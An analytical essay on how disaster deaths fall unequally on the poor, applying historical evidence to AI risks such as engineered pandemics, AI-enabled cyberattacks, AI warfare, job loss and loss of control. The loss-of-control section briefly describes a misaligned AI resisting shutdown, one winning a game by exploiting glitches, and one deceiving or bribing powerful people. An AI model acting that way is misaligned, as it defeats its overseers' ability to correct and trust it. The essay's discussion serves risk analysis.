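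Recovery from a catastrophe is also unequal. People who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests received their compensation in full, while most of what the Marshall Islands' tribunal awarded for nuclear testing there went unpaid. Recovery can sometimes favour the poor, as in England, where wages eventually rose after the Black Death.

Poyer's quarantine of American Samoa blocked exposure, and Maharashtra's public works in 1973 reduced vulnerability. Both show that policy can break the link between poverty and harm without first making people rich.

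### Disasters that nobody picked for being unequal

People who argue that disasters fall on the poor cite 1918, Bengal and Bikini because the harm there was so unequal. They could compile the same list whether unequal disasters were the rule or only half of the total. A better test is to examine every recorded disaster over some period, however the harm was distributed.

The economist Matthew Kahn did roughly this in 2005, using deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries lost fewer people than poor ones, even though they did not have fewer disasters. Democracies and countries with better institutions also lost fewer people. These advantages tend to go together, which makes it hard to say how much each one helps. *Role of income and government responsiveness in reducing the death toll* cites later research in which developed countries had 70 per cent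 fewer disaster deaths than low-income ones, and a study of India in which richer states lost fewer people to floods.

National averages are crude here, since a flood rarely covers a whole country. Teber, Sippel and colleagues (2026), in *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk*, therefore looked at the regions that were hit. They took 7,061 floods, storms, droughts and other climate-related disasters between 1990 and 2020 from EM-DAT, the main public database of disasters, and graded each affected region by its health, education and income. People in the least developed regions were 8.2 times as likely to die in a storm as people in the most developed ones, and three times as likely to die in a flood. The gap remained among floods or storms of similar intensity, so worse weather doesn't explain it.

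The figure for storms is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 2 to 23. It also compares the two ends of the scale. The less developed half of the scale had 64.7 per cent of the people exposed to all these disasters and 75.3 per cent of the deaths. The formula for the mortality ratio gives:

(0.753 ÷ 0.647) ÷ (0.247 ÷ 0.353) ≈ 1.7

That is much closer to the gaps within countries during COVID-19 than to the gap between the two Samoas. The figure is rough because it counts everyone living in an affected district as exposed, including people whose homes stayed dry.

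Less developed regions did not always have higher death rates. In the second most developed group of regions, people were less than half as likely to die in a storm as in the most developed group. Heat waves killed people in the most developed regions at about nine times the rate in the least developed ones. Rich regions have more old people, who are especially vulnerable to heat, but poor regions may also fail to record heat deaths. The data include only 16 heat waves in the least developed regions over 31 years, which seems implausibly few.

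EM-DAT has its own selection problem, because it leaves out events that did little harm. Teber and colleagues found that the weather behind a recorded disaster was typically more extreme in developed regions, presumably because those regions coped with milder storms and floods without a disaster. Leaving out these milder events makes rich regions look more dangerous than they are, so the true gap between rich and poor regions may be wider than the database suggests.

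The link with poverty has also weakened over time. Formetta and Feyen (2019) found in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* that the worldwide death rate among exposed people fell by a factor of 6.5 between the 1980s and 2007–2016. Poorer countries partly caught up with richer ones, though a considerable gap remained. Teber and colleagues found that the typical flood death rate in the least developed regions fell by 61 per cent in three decades. Some of that fall may reflect changes in the group itself, since much of India and China had moved out of it by the end. Storm deaths in the least developed regions remained four to eight times as high as elsewhere.

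Reviews of published studies mostly find that disadvantaged people fare worse in crises. In McGowan and Bambra's review, 86 of 95 studies found more COVID-19 deaths in deprived areas than in affluent ones. McNamara and Bambra (2025), in *The Global Polycrisis and Health Inequalities*, cover several kinds of crisis. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, suicides rose more in parts of Britain with higher unemployment. Black Americans died in Hurricane Katrina at up to four times the white rate, and after Hurricane Maria the risk of death was about 45 per cent higher in Puerto Rico's least developed municipalities than in its most developed ones. This evidence is broader than the usual list of cases, but McNamara and Bambra chose their examples while arguing that crises deepen inequality, so the problem of selection remains.

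Researchers may also be more likely to look for a gap, or to publish one, than to report finding none. Mamelund and colleagues planned a statistical check for this in their influenza review, but the studies differed too much for it to work. The places that matter most are also often missing. Of the 95 COVID-19 studies, 72 came from the Americas and only one from Africa.

Kaikeaw, Kemp and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial and sociodemographic heterogeneities in climate-related mortality*, reviewed 246 studies of extreme temperatures, storms, floods and droughts. They found strong evidence that heat and cold are deadlier for old people. They rated the evidence of higher mortality among people of low social standing as limited for heat and cold and weak for storms and floods. Few of the studies had examined social standing at all, so weak evidence doesn't mean the effect is small. But the role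 of social standing is not firmly established for every kind of disaster.

I would expect the bias in the usual cases to affect the size of the gap much more than its direction.

 

The usual cases therefore seem to exaggerate the normal size of the gap but show its usual direction correctly. But this conclusion comes mostly from local disasters, in which the rest of the world keeps working and can send help. No database contains enough global catastrophes to repeat the test on them.

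### Averages for places and the people who live there

Much of this evidence compares places, and a place's average can be misleading about the individuals who live there. In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 killed more people in Spain's richer regions. One study that McGowan and Bambra cite found that 1 per cent more income per head was associated with 3.1 per cent more deaths. These regional figures do not show that rich Spaniards were more likely to die than poorer ones.

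Imagine a rich city and a poorer rural district:

| | Share who are poor | Deaths per 1,000 poor people | Deaths per 1,000 better-off people | Deaths per 1,000 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich city | 20% | 6 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Poorer district | 80% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The richer place has the higher death rate, possibly just because the virus reached the city first. In both places, though, the poor die at several times the rate of their better-off neighbours.

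Averages can exaggerate a gap too. Decoster, Minten and Spinnewijn (2021), in *The Income Gradient in Mortality during the Covid-19 Crisis*, matched tax and death records for the whole population of Belgium. During the first wave, the link between a municipality's income and its death rate doubled, and differences in local infections fully explained that change. The link between a household's income and its members' risk of death grew much less, and about half of that growth came from where people lived.

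Comparisons of places are still useful when nothing better exists. For influenza, Mamelund and colleagues found no clear difference between studies that measured social standing by individual and those that measured it by area. Newer work tries to combine the two kinds of information. Hill, Gorgulu and colleagues (2025) based the estimate in their title, *One-fifth of the world's population at high risk from climate-related hazards*, on both how vulnerable households are and which hazards threaten the places where they live.

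### Did the disaster add to the gap?

Poor people also die at higher rates in ordinary years, so some or all of the gap seen during a disaster may have existed before it. Suppose that in a normal year 2,000 of every 100,000 poor people die, compared with 1,000 of every 100,000 rich people, a ratio of 2. The table shows excess deaths per 100,000 in three hypothetical disasters that follow.

| Disaster | Excess deaths, poor | Excess deaths, rich | Ratio of excess deaths | Ratio of all deaths that year |
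|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal added risk | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Same ratio as usual | 400 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Larger ratio than usual | 800 | 200 | 4 | 2.3 |

In the last column, which counts all deaths, poor people die at about twice the rate of rich people in all three disasters, even though the first disaster itself killed both groups at the same rate. The ratio for all deaths always lies between the ordinary ratio and the ratio for excess deaths, so a disaster raises it only if the excess deaths are more unequal than ordinary ones. In the second disaster the ratio stays at 2, but the difference between the groups grows from 1,000 to 1,200 deaths per 100,000. Inequality has therefore increased if measured by the difference, but not if measured by the ratio.

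Belgium shows why death rates in a disaster need to be compared with those in ordinary years. During the first wave of COVID-19, men under 65 in the poorest tenth died at about five times the rate of those in the richest tenth. But they had done so in earlier years too, and Decoster and colleagues found no significant excess mortality among people under 65, so it would be a mistake to blame COVID-19 for the gap.

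Among men aged 65 and over, the pandemic caused 326 excess deaths per 100,000 in the poorest tenth and 131 in the richest. But the ratio between the two groups' overall death rates barely rose, because poor men were already dying at much higher rates. Education made a clearer difference, with deaths rising by 30 per cent among older people who had not finished primary school and by 22 per cent among those with higher education.

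In China, the ratio of rural to urban death rates rose from 1.3 in 1957, before the famine, to 2.1 in 1960, so the famine created most of the 1960 gap.

Long-standing inequality can be as deadly as a new disaster. Wrigley-Field (2020), in *US racial inequality may be as deadly as COVID-19*, calculated that about 400,000 more white Americans would have to die in a year for white mortality to reach the lowest level ever recorded among Black Americans. Nearly 700,000 more would have to die for white life expectancy to fall to the highest level Black Americans had ever had.

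## What the cases suggest for different kinds of AI disaster

No AI disaster has yet killed people on the scale of the 1918 influenza or the Bengal famine, so there are no death rates to compare. Past cases can suggest who might die in an AI disaster, but they fit some kinds much better than others. Past pandemics are a useful guide to an AI-assisted one, but there is no close precedent for an AI system that nobody can control.

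For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts late in 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carry on as they are. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, so these are not estimates of the chance of mass death. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks. They rated industries and roles, not countries or social classes, so the study doesn't show which members of the public would suffer most.

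Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that poorer countries would bear a disproportionate share of the harm from an AI disaster. They look five to ten years ahead, to systems that do many kinds of valuable work at least as well as people. They describe six dangers: economic decline, deadlier wars, more durable dictatorships, manipulation, the dominance of Western culture, and mass death caused by a misaligned AI. For each of the first five, they identify something that makes the Global South more vulnerable, such as weak institutions, frequent wars or reliance on cheap labour. They give no reason why people there would be more likely to die from a misaligned AI, and say only that such deaths would be especially unjust because the technology mainly benefits richer countries.

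### An AI-assisted pandemic

AI might help people make a dangerous pathogen that they lack the expertise to make alone. No known epidemic has started this way, and the evidence so far concerns what AI can do and how worried its makers are. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the full biology abilities of the company's most capable model, and the public version blocks or limits them. These precautions suggest that the danger is real, but they don't indicate who would die.

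The 1918 influenza and COVID-19 are the best guides to an engineered pandemic. Both generally killed at higher rates where people were poor, crowded or already ill. Rich countries got most of the early COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, and the WHO's new plan for sharing vaccines is not yet binding. If an engineered virus behaved like COVID-19, a reasonable first guess is that infected people in poor countries would be about twice as likely to die as infected people of the same age in rich ones.

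An engineered virus might not spare the young, as COVID-19 mostly did. Infected people in developing countries were more likely to die of COVID-19 at any given age, but those countries' younger populations roughly offset the higher risk. If a new virus were equally deadly at every age, they would lose that protection, and a virus that killed 1 per cent of infected people in rich countries would kill about 2 per cent in developing ones. The gap would be wider still if children were most at risk.

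A virus that evaded vaccines would narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, but only because more people in rich countries would die. Unequal vaccination, which widened the gap in 2021, would no longer matter. The rest of the gap would remain, since better-off people could still work from home, isolate in a spare room and get oxygen in hospital. AI might also help scientists design a new vaccine faster. That would eventually save lives everywhere, but countries with money and factories would probably get the vaccine first, as they did in 2021.

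A deliberate attack would also differ from a natural outbreak in that the attacker would choose where it started. Someone with a grievance against a powerful state might choose its capital, so the first deaths would be in a rich city. If the disease spread easily, people elsewhere would soon die too.

AI could also weaken the response to an epidemic by making false rumours easier to produce. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, note that disinformation during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo led people to refuse treatment and attack health workers. They think this danger is greater where people live far from any government office. That is plausible, but many people in rich countries refused COVID-19 vaccines too, so it is hard to say where AI-made rumours would do more harm.

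### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

AI can already automate some cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found in tests that Anthropic's Mythos model could quickly carry out a multi-stage attack by itself, according to FinDev Gateway (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. If those companies released their models without safeguards, attacks could become much more frequent and less predictable. This evidence doesn't show whom the attacks would harm.

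Digital economies are clearly more exposed. If the payment system fails, a shop in Stockholm can sell almost nothing, while a market trader who takes cash may hardly notice. A poorer country might nevertheless lose more if it takes longer to recover. As a rough measure:

Loss = share of payments that are electronic × days without them

Suppose an attack stops electronic payments for two days in a rich country where they make up 90 per cent of all payments. The country loses 1.8 days' worth of payments. A poor country where only 30 per cent of payments are electronic loses 3 days' worth if repairs take ten days because few people there know how to do them. I made these numbers up, and nobody has good data on how recovery times differ between countries.

 

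Many poor people also depend on digital services. FinDev Gateway warns that AI could let attackers hit many institutions at once, including the small banks, microfinance lenders and mobile-money companies that serve people on low incomes. It cites the International Monetary Fund's finding that cybersecurity rules for finance are often inadequate in emerging and developing economies. A customer whose mobile-money account stops working may have no other savings.

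### Who can use the best defensive AI?

Among the past cases, the vaccine rollout is the closest parallel to a cyberattack, because some people get software fixes before others, as they did with vaccines. AI can now find security flaws faster than people can repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when it invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

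Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, summarising a Financial Times report, says the new partners came from countries including Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. All of these except India are high-income countries, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The list may be incomplete, since it came from an unnamed source. Anthropic said it intended to reach many more places later.

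Even rich allies of the United States could not rely on access. That same month the US government barred foreign nationals from using the next version, Mythos 5, and the related but more restricted Fable 5. VPN Central's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5* reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which had been invited to join Glasswing, learned that it could no longer have access. When the government relented, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. For a few weeks, access depended more on nationality than on wealth, much as it had when India held back vaccine exports in 2021.

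By late November 2026, security teams could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. Anthropic's description of the model does not list the approved teams' countries, so we can't tell whether access has become more equal.

Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that early warning matters as well as access, because a country can only prepare for a danger it knows about. Early warning helped American Samoa in 1918 because its governor had read about the influenza in the newspapers.

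However, a list of who has the model probably makes protection look more unequal than it is. Anyone can copy a software fix, whereas a dose of vaccine protects one person. If a Glasswing partner repairs a program used worldwide, a hospital in Malawi is safer as soon as it installs the update. Anthropic chose many partners for this reason, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company has also set up a fund of $35 million in credits for work that includes repairing open-source software, which anyone can use for free.

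The hospital still has to install the update, but it may have nobody to do it, or its software may be so old that the maker no longer fixes it. A published fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers, which makes anyone who updates late an easier target than before. Programs that only one country uses, such as a local tax system, may get no attention from the big partners.

### Does resilience in rich countries protect poor ones?

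Some dangerous AI models will probably spread regardless of the rules, so many people in AI policy want societies to become better at withstanding attacks and accidents. One argument on AI safety forums is that companies could use this as an excuse to release a model once America and Europe had prepared for it, even if much of the world had not. The preparations include trusted institutions, disease surveillance, good hospitals and engineers who can restore a power grid, and a country can't acquire these in a year or two.

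There are three main replies to the forum argument. Some protections may be simple enough for any government to adopt, as airports everywhere adopted new security checks after the attacks of September 2001. Others, such as software fixes, are hard to invent but easy to copy. Governments can also buy some protection from foreign companies, although they would then depend on those companies for their safety. According to the forum argument, these measures would help but probably would not be enough against the worst attacks. That seems right for a pandemic but less so for hacking. The argument also includes the caveat that "the developing world" is too broad a term, since India could prepare far better than the Democratic Republic of Congo.

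A harder objection is that delaying a model also delays its benefits to poor countries. A system that could help an attacker might also help a clinic with no doctor. But this is a reason to weigh the benefits against the dangers in those countries, and the forum argument is that companies might not consider those dangers at all.

Some evidence suggests that preparation is uneven. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states they had data on showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Several had teams that respond to computer attacks, but none had an AI safety institute. Most countries elsewhere don't have one either, and having one does not by itself make people safer.

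Abungu and colleagues doubt that governments in the Global South could protect people by acting alone. If they blocked a dangerous model, users could get around the block with a virtual private network, which hides their location, and the computers running the model would usually be abroad. They therefore want these governments to form coalitions and influence AI companies while the systems are still in development. The companies might not listen, just as the United States kept testing nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands after the Marshallese petitioned against it.

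Compensation is likely to be unequal as well. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a South-East Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may be able to sue the local company, but it is unclear whether the American company owes them anything. Where insurance is scarce, they may get nothing from either. Tran considers whether an international fund could pay without proof of fault, as some schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries do, but doubts that rival powers would agree to one. Such a fund would also need enough money, which the Marshall Islands' tribunal lacked.

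### AI in war

The people who build AI weapons often live in different countries from the people under fire. Abungu and colleagues report that for 40 years Africa, Asia and the Middle East have had the most wars involving governments, with about 31 in Africa in 2020. Companies in the Global North and China build most of the advanced AI. Nuclear testing is the closest parallel in this respect, because governments also kept that danger away from most of their own voters.

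The best-known example from 2026 is the American and Israeli war on Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that an American system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. We don't know whether the children would have lived if people had chosen the targets without AI.

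Abungu and colleagues also expect AI to make wars more frequent. A government that sends machines instead of soldiers loses fewer of its own people, so voters have less reason to object. Nearly all the deaths are on the other side, and those who order such an attack need not share the danger, unlike the British officers who led attacks on foot in the First World War.

Some scholars think that armed groups in poor countries will lack the knowledge and computers to use the most advanced weapons. Abungu and colleagues reply that these groups can buy or smuggle the weapons, adapt commercial drones, or get arms from foreign allies. Critics already accuse Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates of arming the sides in Sudan's war. If armed groups cannot use the most advanced weapons, civilians in poor countries would have less to fear from local militias but would still be in danger from foreign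 armies.

The comparison with nuclear testing fails if powerful states fight each other. Their cities, bases and data centres would be the main targets, and if the war became nuclear, the resulting famine could hit northern countries hardest. Automated systems might make such a war more likely, because a mistaken attack could set off a counterattack before anyone had time to think. Cheaper drones could also bring the danger closer to the rich, since a small group can now use them to threaten a capital that was once out of its reach.

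Governments can use the same technology against their own people. Ugandan police say that facial recognition has helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists fear it will also help police find protesters. Abungu and colleagues argue that machines would obey orders that soldiers might refuse, which would make a dictatorship harder to overthrow. They also argue that courts in many poor countries are too weak to intervene. Their evidence, which is mostly about past dictatorships, shows that some governments would want such tools. But they also cite China, which is far richer than Uganda, as already using AI for surveillance, so such use is not confined to poor countries.

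### Sudden loss of work

Amartya Sen's account of famine is a useful guide to mass unemployment. If AI took over most paid work within a few years, many people would be in the position of a farm labourer who can't find work, even though the economy might be producing more than ever.

Workers in rich countries are more exposed to automation by generative AI. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reports that it puts 14.2 per cent of jobs in high-income countries at risk, compared with 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income ones. *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows* (Kitson, 2026) also gives the share of jobs in which AI could make workers more productive.

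| | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk of automation | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| Jobs AI could make more productive | 18.7% | 16.2% |

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that for each job at risk from AI, poorer countries have 3.6 that could benefit and rich countries have 1.3. It also finds that ChatGPT has so far displaced far more workers in high-income countries than in poorer ones.

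But the same study finds that few people in developing countries have social insurance, such as unemployment benefit. This can matter more than the number of jobs lost:

Workers left with no income = share who lose their jobs × share of those without benefits

Suppose every job at risk disappears and a fifth of the people who lose one in rich countries have no benefits. About 2.8 per cent of all workers there (14.2 × 0.2) would then have neither a job nor benefits. The share in poorer countries would be the same if 63 per cent of those who lost their jobs had no benefits (2.84 ÷ 4.5), and higher if the percentage without benefits were higher. The threefold gap in exposure therefore overstates the difference in how many workers would be left without support.

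The benefits of AI may also arrive late in poor countries. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that a World Bank and International Labour Organization study of 135 countries found that people whose jobs AI could automate are often online already, so they could lose work quickly. People AI could help often have no reliable internet. *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026) lists electricity, data, skills and strong institutions among the other things many countries still lack.

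The World Bank's figures don't include every way that people could lose income. The fishermen of Bengal lost theirs because their customers had less to spend. The same could happen to a garment worker in Bangladesh who sews for European shoppers, even if no machine could sew as cheaply as she does. Abungu and colleagues also fear that rich countries will bring work home once machines can do it. United Nations University's *The Algorithm Divide* goes further and argues that poor countries will lose their main route to growth, selling what they can produce relatively cheaply.

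Employment figures don't yet show such a collapse. The World Bank found that employment in developing countries had risen in the sectors most exposed to AI. But generative AI is already changing jobs in South Asia, especially at companies with international connections. Capable robots would be a greater danger to poor countries, because they could do the manual work that, by the World Bank's estimates, protects those countries.

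Unlike the Bengal famine, mass unemployment caused by AI could come as the world grew richer. There would then be more money to help people who had lost their jobs, and food prices would not need to rise. But most of the profits might be in the United States or China. The American government could tax an American AI company to support American workers, but the Philippine government would find it much harder to tax that company. Central Banking's *Global AI imbalances expected to hit emerging markets hardest* describes an International Monetary Fund panel in April 2026 at which speakers heard that tax revenue as well as wages might fall most in emerging markets.

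In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) think that many people in the Global South are more likely to be shut out of the economy than replaced by machines. They expect AI systems to decide who gets loans, insurance, contracts and public help. Such systems favour people with steady records that a computer can check, and a street trader who deals in cash has none. If she can't get a loan, she can't build a repayment history, which makes the next refusal more likely. She could lose out long before a robot could do her job. People would be divided within countries as well as between them, because the rich in Lagos or São Paulo have bank accounts, companies and foreign contacts.

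Lechuga López and Lara don't test this theory. Researchers could test it by comparing loans to informal traders before and after banks adopt AI. The effect might be small, since many street traders could never get a bank loan anyway. AI might even help some by letting lenders use other kinds of records. But in Bangladesh, the World Bank found shortcomings in algorithms that used mobile-phone data to identify poor people for aid, so replacing ordinary records is not easy.

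More disturbingly, the cases suggest that AI could leave the powerful with no need for poor people's work. Colonial governments exploited people but needed their labour. In 1943, Calcutta's employers supplied rice to their workers because the war depended on their work. If machines had run the factories and docks, those workers might have starved along with rural labourers. The danger would be greatest where people had neither useful work nor a vote, because voters could still demand help.

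### Loss of control

An AI system would be out of control if it pursued goals that nobody intended and people could not stop it. Abungu and colleagues give a small example of an unintended goal, in which an AI system won a game by exploiting glitches instead of playing well. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 per cent over five years, but this estimate includes deliberate misuse as well as loss of control. Neither the example nor the estimate shows whom an uncontrolled system would harm.

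If an AI system caused a partial collapse, existing inequalities would probably again affect who suffered most. Suppose it took over the computers that run ports and power stations, though its goal was not to harm people. Countries with food reserves, spare generators and engineers would recover sooner, and those that import their grain might go hungry. This is conjecture, but it relies only on familiar differences in exposure and vulnerability.

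The powerful might suffer first if an AI acted against people who could interfere with it. Abungu and colleagues describe how a misaligned AI might resist being shut down, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. The people most able to shut it down are company engineers, government officials and soldiers, mainly in the United States and China. Unlike a farmer in Kiribati, who is no threat to the AI, they would be in danger because of their position, as junior officers were in 1914.

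An AI system might get more from powerful people by deceiving or bribing them than by attacking them, at least while it still needed their money and machines. Even if it attacked them first, most of the dead might be elsewhere. An attack that paralysed the US government could stop food aid to Sudan, where people have far less to fall back on.

Abungu and colleagues suggest that people in the Global South may be easier for AI to manipulate, because surveys find more trust in AI in countries such as Brazil and India, and because people there have less schooling on average. But people can trust a useful product without believing everything it says, and the surveys did not measure how easily people could be deceived.

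If an AI system killed nearly everyone but didn't hunt down survivors, those left might include people on remote islands and others who need little from the outside world. Human extinction would eliminate these differences in who survives.

### Is AI too different from past hazards?

One objection to all these comparisons is that a capable AI, unlike a virus, could study whatever protects the rich and find a way round it. American Samoa's quarantine worked because influenza could arrive only by boat and could not look for another way in. Wealth would protect people less against such an AI, but it would probably still help. Human enemies also adapt, and in most wars people with money still find it easier to leave.

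Speed is another difference. During COVID-19, the gap between countries widened as some waited for vaccines. An attack by software could be over in hours. A fix that reached one country a week before another would then protect neither from the first attack. People would depend on what they already had, such as backup power, cash and stored food. Rich households usually have more of these, though a subsistence farmer may have more food than a family in a London flat.

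Unlike a virus or a bomb, AI could also narrow the gap. If it could diagnose diseases, repair software and teach engineers at almost no cost, poor countries might get protection they could never afford before. The World Bank hopes for something like this and thinks developing countries could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. But this would require reliable electricity, internet access, skills and sound institutions, which are often scarce in the places where past disasters killed the most people.
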